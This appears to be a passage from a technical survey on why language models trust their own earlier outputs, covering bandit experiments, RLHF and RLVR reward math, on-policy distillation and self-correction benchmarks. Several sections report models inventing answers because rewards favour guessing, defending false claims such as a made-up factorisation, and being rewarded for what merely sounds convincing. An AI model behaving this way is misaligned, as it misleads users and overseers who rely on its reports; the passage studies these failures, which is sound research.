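A model can also be wrong about its own future moves. Douglas and colleagues call it predictor-policy incoherence when a model chooses its current move as if its later moves will be as poor as those of the players in its training data. The hidden fact here is the player's skill, and the model judges a good opening to be bad if weak players usually waste it.

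Their example is a game in which a player lays three cards, each either a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A hand that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and a hand that starts with a diamond but contains a heart loses. Among players who choose at random, an opening diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because two more diamonds have to follow it. Suppose a model learns from these players and selects its moves by predicting what a winner would have played. It opens with a diamond only a third of the time, because two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. Yet it would win every game it opened with a diamond, because every winner who started that way went on to play two more.

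Retraining the model on the games it wins gradually removes the error. The first version wins two thirds of its games, and half of those wins open with a diamond. The second version therefore opens with a diamond half the time, and the third does so two thirds of the time. The odds of choosing this better opening double with each round of retraining.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on optimal play in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, provided the starting model gives every move some probability and each round of retraining fits the winning games exactly. Keeping only the wins improves the choice of moves, but it would ruin a forecast of how games end, as the prize-or-frog game showed. A model could thus approach perfect play while becoming badly overconfident about results.

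The researchers tested the idea on tic-tac-toe with a network of 2.7 million parameters trained on all 255,168 possible games. They instructed it to play as a winner would, against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. In the table, a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. Incoherence is the KL divergence between the moves the model plays when told to win and the moves it predicts without that instruction. Each figure averages four repetitions.

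| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when moving first | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Score when moving second | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Incoherence when moving first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Incoherence when moving second | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |

After retraining, the model played better, even when it moved second, although it had never moved second in the retraining games. Its incoherence fell and then rose, and for the first player it ended above its starting value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. But it is unclear whether the scores rose because the model stopped underestimating itself or because practice against a weak opponent helps.

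### Language models at the bandit

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit problem in text form. The arms were coloured buttons, and the prompt listed the presses so far and their rewards. To measure copying, they generated short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded which of ten buttons the model favoured next. They counted a choice as copying only if it was the most frequent button and a different button had given a higher reward. The 2-billion-parameter model copied in 96% of cases and the 27-billion-parameter model in 14%. The larger model mostly chose the button with the highest reward it had seen.

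A random program wrote these histories, so the test doesn't show how a model responds to its own choices. It is still relevant to the confound, because random presses, like a model's own, give no information about the buttons except through their rewards. The effect of size is harder to reconcile with the theory. A larger model should be just as prone to the confound if its training data are the same kind, and both models had already been instruction-tuned. Much of the small model's copying may therefore be due to its limited general ability.

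Schmied and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning and choices, using the payoffs as rewards. Copying fell from 70% to 35% on histories with up to ten repetitions but remained high on histories with many. This may be because training included few or no histories with so many repetitions. Training games lasted only 50 presses, so the model never practised on a run of 90 identical presses, and it would have produced fewer long runs as it learned to vary its choices.

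In the same study, Schmied and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make the small model imitate upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. The model roughly matched UCB's performance. This was off-policy imitation, which latched in much of Swamy and colleagues' map. But UCB chooses using only the visible record, so its choices contain no hidden information and the action term cancels. The theory therefore predicts no delusion here, which is consistent with the result.

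A model can also make a bad choice while holding correct beliefs. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate UCB's values before pressing a button. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When its calculation was right, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58%. Reinforcement learning could correct such behaviour without changing any belief. At tic-tac-toe, the small model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This gain is also evidence of skill only, because the whole board is visible.

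*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In games of 300 pulls, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model chose the best arm 63% of the time. Imitating UCB raised this to 81%, and three forms of reinforcement learning raised it to between 80% and 86%. But in 5% to 9% of games, the trained models never pulled the best arm after round 150, which didn't happen in any of the untrained model's games. That is only three to six games out of 64, and UCB itself did the same in three.

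The confound probably doesn't explain these failures, because the prompt gave only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, with no record of individual choices. The models' written reasoning suggests a different cause. One version, rewarded for matching UCB's choices, nearly always wrote down an altered formula. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm grows as the game goes on, so the algorithm always returns to it eventually. In the altered formula, the bonus depends only on how often the model has pulled that arm, so a few unlucky pulls can rule it out for good. This resembles latching, but the model gives too much weight to a few bad rewards, not to its own past choices. Chen and colleagues trained on games of 50 pulls, where abandoning an arm too early loses less reward than it does over 300.

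### Other reasons to repeat a choice

The wording of a bandit task also affects how much a model explores. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that language models explored less when the names of the arms hinted at their value, which improved performance when the hint was right and severely reduced it when the hint was wrong. Models also explored much more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones. A model that keeps pulling one arm may therefore be responding to the arm's name or the scale of the rewards.

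Another possibility is that models simply copy text already in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small instruction-tuned models on tool calls, which are written commands to other software. Each model's context contained a failed call and the resulting error message. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. The correct call, which shares most of its tokens with the failed one, also became more probable, though by much less. These results suggest that the models were copying the text itself.

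But a model that assumed an informed author wrote the failed call would also favour it after a neutral acknowledgement. Gumaan's comparison separates the effect of the call from that of the error message, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both attribute the repetition to the call. Gumaan also made the failed calls by corrupting correct ones, rather than using the models' own, so that every model faced the same test. The study did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

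Much stronger systems can be just as persistent. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by frontier agents to train another language model. The agents could revise their strategy after each training run, but did so in only 2.1% of transitions between runs. Their default strategy depended on the agent, not the task. When people reviewed the plan before training began, the agents settled on a different strategy but stuck to it just as firmly. A single instruction partway through improved the result by up to 17.44 points compared with letting the agent continue on the same budget, so the agents could carry out a better plan but did not look for one themselves. They may have taken their earlier choice as evidence that it was right, but a fixed preference for a familiar method would produce the same behaviour.

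## What RLHF and reasoning training hold a model accountable for

In Douglas and colleagues' padlock game, the model's forecasts improved because training scored them. Training for chat assistants and reasoning models instead scores the text the model writes, and rarely scores a forecast. That score may or may not depend on whether the text is true.

### One training step

In a step of RLVR, the model samples several answers to a prompt, such as a broken program to repair. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal, with 16 attempts at each task. In each attempt, the model writes some reasoning and a command, the terminal runs the command, and the output joins the context for the next turn. After at most 16 turns, a program tests the result and awards 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

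Group relative policy optimisation then turns the rewards into a weight for each attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's weight. If the model wrongly wrote that a file was missing and then fixed the bug anyway, training reinforces the false remark along with the fix. RLHF follows the same steps but replaces the tests with a learned score and usually adds a KL penalty.

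Only the tokens that the model wrote receive a gradient. *What Broke & Why* describes the usual rule for agent records as a mask that assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and 0 to tool results, retrieved pages and anything from the user or the system. The model still reads the text marked 0, which affects what it writes next, but training never checks how well the model predicted that text. If a model predicts that its tests will pass and they fail, training penalizes the error only if it leads to a worse final result.

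Shrivastava and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, from 35% to 60% on 100 held-out tasks, but barely changed how well it predicted the terminal's output. Adding a small loss for predicting that output, computed on the model's own attempts, cut the average prediction error per token from 0.24 to 0.07 and raised success to 65%. When they gave this loss four times the weight, runs could collapse into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

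The added loss is close to the prediction penalty that Ortega and colleagues recommended. It uses the model's own attempts, including failures, so the action factors cancel. But Shrivastava and colleagues measured prediction on records from a different, larger model. Their result shows that the trained model predicts terminal behavior better, but it doesn't show that the model no longer overestimates how well its own commands will work.

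### Predicting what follows an expert's command

The SFT stage that often precedes reinforcement learning can make such forecasts worse. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions recorded by a stronger model. With the usual mask, the models predicted terminal output less well than before SFT. If reinforcement learning then leaves forecasts roughly unchanged, that loss in accuracy remains after both stages.

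Removing the mask from the terminal output barely changed agents' performance after SFT but did change it after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of tasks on a single attempt, up from 5.6% with the mask. The 8-billion-parameter model solved slightly fewer tasks on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more when given 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

*What Broke & Why* warns against this change, arguing that a model trained to predict tool output will invent results instead of calling the tool. The theory suggests a narrower worry about whose commands came before the output. A stronger model's commands work more often than the student's will, so a student that learns what usually follows them may expect its own commands to work just as often, like the imitator that expects a prize in whichever box it opens. Zhang and colleagues used the stronger model's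 sessions for SFT but did not test whether the resulting models were overconfident about their own commands.

The form of the loss also affects calibration. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the −log *p* penalty for an observed token with 1 − *p*, and drops the penalty once *p* passes a threshold, so that the model does not waste capacity on random strings and product names. This loss does not produce calibrated forecasts, though it may be a sensible way to learn how an environment works. If a command fails 60% of the time, the average of −log *p* is lowest at a forecast of 0.6, whereas the average of 1 − *p* keeps falling as the forecast of failure rises. The forecast therefore rises to the threshold, whatever the true rate.

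### What example answers teach

SFT also affects how a model treats its own statements of fact. In the earlier example with twenty possible authors, the spurious factor was 361 to 1 because people named the right author 95% of the time. If the people who write example answers look up every paper and are right 99% of the time, the factor is 0.99/(0.01/19), or 1,881 to 1. More careful examples therefore strengthen the confound, and they also place it in the assistant's turn, which the model itself will later write.

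John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer, *Solo*. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to answer from what it has learned, but otherwise it trains the model to answer without the relevant knowledge. The person who wrote the example usually cannot tell whether the model has learned the fact. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained to imitate a larger model's answers.

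Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument in more detail. A model trained on an example question whose answer it does not know may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but does little for other questions, or it may learn a general habit of making answers up. Under reinforcement learning, this habit scores badly over many questions because invented answers are usually wrong. However, reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. Goldberg therefore proposed teaching the phrase with some SFT examples first, then using rewards to teach the model when to say it.

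One reader of the essay objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, models hallucinated less after SFT alone than after RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest version. A third objected that fine-tuning the whole network can teach it the missing fact, so that it is no longer guessing.

Schulman and Goldberg explain why a model guesses, while the confound concerns what it does after guessing. A single SFT example can teach both behaviors. To a model that has never heard of the film, *Solo* is one title among many, but the rest of the example was written by someone who knew the title was right and built on it without hesitation. Schulman seems to have had something similar in mind. According to The Decoder, he distinguished wrong guesses from "pattern completion behavior", which includes continuing a mistake the model has already made.

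### A teacher that scores each token

On-policy distillation replaces the written example with the student's own text. It works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is usually a stronger model rather than a copy of the student that has seen the solution. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, each token's reward is log *q* − log π, where *q* is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. The reward is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and −3.9 when the student's is 0.5 and the teacher's is 0.01.

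On-policy distillation is popular because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to bring a model to 67.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours to reach 74.4%.

This reward can miss a wrong final answer, as one of the lab's examples shows. A question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student treats it as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly by itself, penalises the phrases that led to the student's mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. The lab also scores each token only on its own probability, not on the penalties that later tokens receive. The student therefore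 learns not to begin the mistaken reasoning, but it learns to abandon that reasoning partway through only if the teacher would have done so after reading the same text.

Suppose a teacher knows who wrote a paper, and a student picks one of twenty names at random. The teacher would retract a wrong name with probability 0.99 and a right one with probability 0.01. The student is wrong 95% of the time and cannot tell when, so the teacher's average advice is to retract with probability 0.94. The lab's reward slightly exaggerates the majority view and would bring the student to 0.98. If the teacher instead elaborates on whatever name it finds in the text, the student learns to do the same, so a teacher with the confound passes it on even though the student wrote every token of the training text.

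Stronger models sometimes fail to recover from a student's mistakes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, replayed 200 errors that a student with 9 billion parameters had made on competition mathematics. A teacher three times its size either continued from the error or restarted from just before it, with the same remaining budget. In 65 cases, the teacher succeeded at least half the time when it continued from the error. In another 34, it always failed when it continued and always succeeded when it restarted. Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases by these same outcomes, which partly accounts for the contrast between the groups. The teacher may also fail because its budget runs out rather than because it relies on the erroneous text. Still, in those 34 cases the teacher could solve the problem, but its continuations from the error would have given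 the student only failed attempts.

### How far a reward can move the model

The bandit example used a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived it for complete answers from a language model. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the answer, π₀ the starting model, *r* the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

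*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

and the best possible policy is

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof consists of substituting π\* into the objective, which becomes

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

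The result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes from this that RLHF can be seen as conditioning the pretrained model on earning a high reward. On this view, the trained model still produces the starting model's text, but with high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer. The relative probability of two answers changes only if their rewards differ.

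Suppose the starting model retracts a false claim with probability 0.10, so the odds of retracting are 1 to 9. If a retraction earns 1 more unit of reward than carrying on, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by e² = 7.39, to 0.82 to 1, which is a probability of 0.45. If the grader does not detect that the claim is false and scores both continuations the same, the factor is e⁰ = 1 and the probability stays at 0.10. Even with a perfect grader, raising the probability to 0.95 would take a reward difference of about 2.6 units at the same β.

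The penalty also protects a model's uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Suppose one of the twenty names has a 10% chance of being right and the others have slightly under 5% each. A policy that maximises the number of right answers always gives the most likely name, so it assigns that name a probability of 1, although the evidence supports only 0.10. After such training, a model's token probabilities reflect which answer scores highest and no longer show its uncertainty about the author.

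### Training without the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning training, including the one Shrivastava and colleagues used, leave out the penalty. The blogger nrehiew explains in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that trainers worry less about the model drifting from its starting point when the reward comes from a reliable check. Without the penalty, the ceiling in the retraction example disappears, so if only answers with a retraction pass the check, their probability can rise to 1.

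Training may not fix what the check ignores. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model, in KL divergence, among all those that always pass. If the network can represent every policy, the result is the starting model's distribution with the failing answers removed and the rest rescaled. When a false claim passes with or without a retraction, both continuations keep their original proportions, so the probability of retracting stays at 0.10.

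Their experiments support this. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. As the model improved at the new task, its results on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while those of SFT models fell. To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own samples and two on outside text, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The model stayed close to its starting point under both on-policy methods and moved further away under both off-policy ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the effect to on-policy data rather than to the KL term. It reports that SFT works nearly as well if the trainer draws fresh samples from the model at every epoch, but not if all the samples come from the initial model.

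The property that preserves a model's skills would also preserve its delusions. However, the theorem assumes that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two is also available. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption. Changing one behaviour in a network can also change others that were never rewarded or penalised.

### Claims that graders cannot check

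In RLHF, the reward depends only indirectly on whether an answer is true. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. A claim's truth affects the reward only if a person notices whether it is true, the reward model learns to predict that person's judgement, and the judgement outweighs everything else about the answer. In the talk that The Decoder reported, Schulman said that labellers may lack the information to verify a statement, so in practice they reward "what's convincing, what sounds right". A long answer may also contain one false claim among many true ones. The reward model he described learned only which of two answers people preferred, with no good measure of how much better it was.

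The formula for π\* quantifies these weaknesses. The table uses the earlier example, in which β is 0.5 and the starting model retracts with probability 0.10. It assumes that the reward model averages over graders who notice the false claim and graders who do not.

| What graders do | Average advantage of retracting | Probability of retracting after training |
|---|---|---|
| Always notice the false claim | 1 | 0.45 |
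| Notice it 30% of the time, otherwise indifferent | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Never notice it, and are indifferent | 0 | 0.10 |
| Notice it 30% of the time, otherwise prefer the confident version by 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Never notice it, and prefer the confident version by 1 | −1 | 0.01 |

A mild preference for confident answers is enough to cancel the effect of graders who catch nearly a third of the false claims. In that case, training a model on its own samples makes it slightly less willing to retract.

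Automatic checks have a different gap, in that training on them can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then asked them questions that have no answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. All four models declined less often after training. Three then declined at most 1% of a set of unanswerable word problems, and the fourth declined 8%.

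This is because the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper by Vempala and researchers at OpenAI, makes this point about post-training in general.

One of their examples looks much like a self-delusion. In the problem, someone writes consecutive numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The problem gives the average of the rest, but not where the numbers started or how many there were. The trained model wrote that there were 18, used that as if it were given, and answered 37. It may have treated its own assumption as information, or it may have learned that any answer scores better than none.

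Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. After this training, the two general-purpose Qwen models declined 81% and 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and the Llama model declined 79%. The smallest model declined only 4%. The effect extended to factual questions, where the Qwen models declined 94% and 99%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by up to 10 percentage points, perhaps partly because the training data were imperfect. In a manual check, about 13% of the rewritten problems were not properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

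These results qualify the finding that on-policy training leaves other behaviour unchanged. The training problems were all mathematical, yet refusals of factual questions also fell. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance from the starting model on the task they trained, and none of their benchmarks tested whether a model declines unanswerable questions. A reward can evidently improve or worsen how a model handles questions it cannot answer, even when they are very different from the training problems.

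### Rewards for doubt

The obvious fix is to score a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a heavy penalty for an error. Vempala proposes what he calls behavioural calibration. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*c*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so a model that gives each of twenty names a 5% chance should decline to name an author.

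This rewards a good decision before the guess. To correct the belief that follows a guess, the grader can ask the model how confident it is and penalise the squared difference between its answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has guessed "Maxwell" at random, with a 5% chance of being right. If it has the delusion and reports 95%, its average penalty is 0.86. Reporting 5% gives the lowest possible average, 0.05. This reward addresses the confound directly because it checks the model's confidence in its own guess against an outcome that comes from outside the model. It needs a grader who knows who wrote the paper, and it trains what the model reports, which may differ from the belief it acts on in later sentences.

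*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* (Joglekar, Chen, Wu et al.) describes how OpenAI also rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for confessing, on request, to any violations of its instructions or policies in its latest response. To earn that reward, the model has to check what it just wrote instead of assuming it was right. It can usually find a broken instruction by rereading the conversation, but the conversation may not contain the evidence against a fact it invented.

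Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) targeted false claims directly in *Features as Rewards*. They used the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model with web search labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers trained probes, which are small readouts of a network's internal activity, to predict these labels. When the probes flagged a claim, the researchers asked Gemma in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retraction or correction, and the reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

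With the probes still running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time, the trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 13 came from corrections that resolved the flagged claim. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate.

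That last figure could arise because uncorrected false statements encourage further ones, or because a visible correction reminds the model to be careful. Prasad and colleagues attribute the result to the model's ability to learn from examples in its context. The trained model produced 31% fewer hallucinations without inserted corrections, and the untrained model did about as well with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. In both cases, a probe rather than the model flagged the claims to recheck.

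## Whether reasoning training teaches models to doubt their earlier steps

The argument that on-policy training removes the confound is strongest for mathematics and programming, because a model that builds on a false step usually gets the final answer wrong and loses the reward.

Suppose a model gets an early step wrong in 30% of its attempts at a problem. If it carries on without checking the step, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it stops to rework the step, it repairs 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, so it succeeds in 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 93% of attempts. Attempts that include the check receive more reward on average, so RLVR makes checking more common, provided the model already checks sometimes by chance. The advantage disappears when the step is wrong in fewer than about 2.4% of attempts, because checking then spoils more steps than it repairs.

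The same reward can reinforce the mistake itself, since it credits every token of a successful attempt equally. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, call this a credit assignment problem, because the reward does not identify which steps led to success. Much of the misassigned credit averages out over many attempts, because training favours a step only if attempts that include it succeed more often than those that take a different step at the same point. But if the model reliably corrects a mistake, making it barely lowers the reward. And if a false shortcut gives the right answer on the training problems, the reward does not train the model to question it.

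### Answers that snowball

Researchers had documented the failure before reasoning training became common. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time and then defended it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. It answered 17% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 40% correctly. When the researchers asked the models about their false supporting claims in a new session, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

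Three causes could produce this pattern. The model may believe its first answer, because people who write that a number is not prime have usually found a factor. It may be unable to find the error. Or it may support its first answer out of habit, because in ordinary text an explanation supports the answer before it. The new session rules out inability for most of the false claims, but belief and habit would both lead the model to invent a factorisation. The prime-number questions are weaker evidence than the rest. The right answer was always "yes" at first and "no" in the follow-up, so a model that tends to answer "no" would show the same pattern.

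Asking the models to think step by step reduced their error rates to 30% or less on each of the three sets of questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, it made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately. Reasoning first helped mainly by delaying the answer until the model had done some work. OpenAI had already trained both models with RLHF, which evidently had not taught them to abandon an early mistake.

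The pattern also appears in long factual answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a later study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reports that an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Some of this reflects topics that a model knows nothing about. In answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratios were only 1.08 and 1.71. Even within one answer, though, some details are harder than others, so errors could cluster without causing one another. The ratio also has more room to rise in a larger model if it makes fewer errors overall.

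### Learning to revise an answer

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of teaching a model to correct its own work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a mathematics problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and tried again without being told whether its first answer was right. The last two columns of the table show percentages of all problems.

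| Further training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe, an on-policy method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

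SFT on successful revisions made the model change more right answers to wrong ones. The first answer in those examples was always wrong, so they never showed a right answer being left alone. Human-written text has the opposite bias, because most of its statements are true and writers delete their mistakes. How much a model relies on its earlier work depends on how often such work was right in its training data. On-policy data have an advantage here because they contain right and wrong first attempts in the proportions the model produces them.

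Before training with SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a model's accuracy in mathematics fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts; after training, it rose by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so the training mostly taught the model when to keep its answer. In programming, however, SCoRe nearly doubled the share of problems that another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, fixed on its second attempt, from 7.9% to 15.2%. It also slightly reduced the share that the model changed from right to wrong.

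On-policy data mattered most when models had to correct their own mistakes. When the task was to repair faulty programs written by an older model, SFT on paired answers scored 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When each model revised its own programs, the SFT model's score fell by 1.8 points between attempts, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2. In a separate mathematics test, the SFT model got better during training at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

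Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts did not teach the model to revise. It instead learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to revise. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a first stage that rewarded better second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. They then trained both attempts together, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus.

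Later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and reconsider, but the word is a poor measure of doubt. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight models, found that most of the reflection after a model's first candidate answer reaffirmed that answer. Usually, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These counts exclude any checking before the first candidate answer, which rewarding correct final answers would also encourage.

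### The same error in a different turn

To find out whether a model can correct an error but doesn't, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Many of the errors were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3, so the models had the knowledge to fix them.

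The confound predicts this after ordinary SFT, in which the assistant's turn nearly always contains a correct answer. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several training sets. The median example in ordinary SFT sets had none, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Nearly all the traces were about subjects other than mathematics, but the model also improved on mathematical problems.

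Off-policy training can therefore reduce misplaced trust if its examples include mistakes. A reasoning model that wrote a trace without seeing the solution was often guessing in its early steps, so, by the earlier argument about data from other actors, those steps are weaker evidence than a human expert's finished answer. If the first answers in such traces were right half the time, the spurious factor in the twenty-name example would fall from 361 to 19. Models that DeepSeek trained with SFT on 600,000 reasoning traces had blind spots 84% smaller than those of the comparison Llama models.

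Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots, but whether a model doubts its earlier steps can depend on its mode. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 89% of the time in thinking mode and 4.5% in non-thinking mode, although both modes use the same network. Adding "Wait" after the error raised the non-thinking figure to 79%, so the model was able to correct many of these errors in that mode. But people usually write "Wait" when they have noticed a problem, so the word may weaken the model's belief in the error as well as interrupt its habit of continuing.

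Inserted errors are also a poor guide to how often models in ordinary use miss mistakes they could correct. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them again as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, because a model may still miss an error it could have found. But the figures are low enough that inability could explain many of the original misses.

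### Errors inserted into longer reasoning

Results for longer reasoning seem to conflict. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct solutions by nine reasoning models, altered them partway through and let each model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer, though the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) did noticeably worse.

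By contrast, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found large losses, up to 92% of a model's original accuracy. They put longer passages at the start of the reasoning, including complete solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In the first study, the models had usually done some correct work before the change, and all nine had already solved every problem. Their context was therefore highly informative, and the theory predicts that one spurious piece of evidence does little harm in such a context.

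The cause of the failures seems to depend on the type of passage. Yang, Lee and colleagues found that the larger models, when asked directly, recognised almost perfectly that a passage about a different question was irrelevant, but often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The models are unlikely to have believed the passage, since the real question was still in view, so this looks like a habit of continuing text. The researchers read 30 of these failures. In 28, the model went on in the style of the inserted text, and in 29 it stopped to reconsider but only checked details within the wrong problem. When a passage tackled the right question incorrectly, the models were poor at spotting the fault even when asked, which suggests that they lacked the ability to find it.

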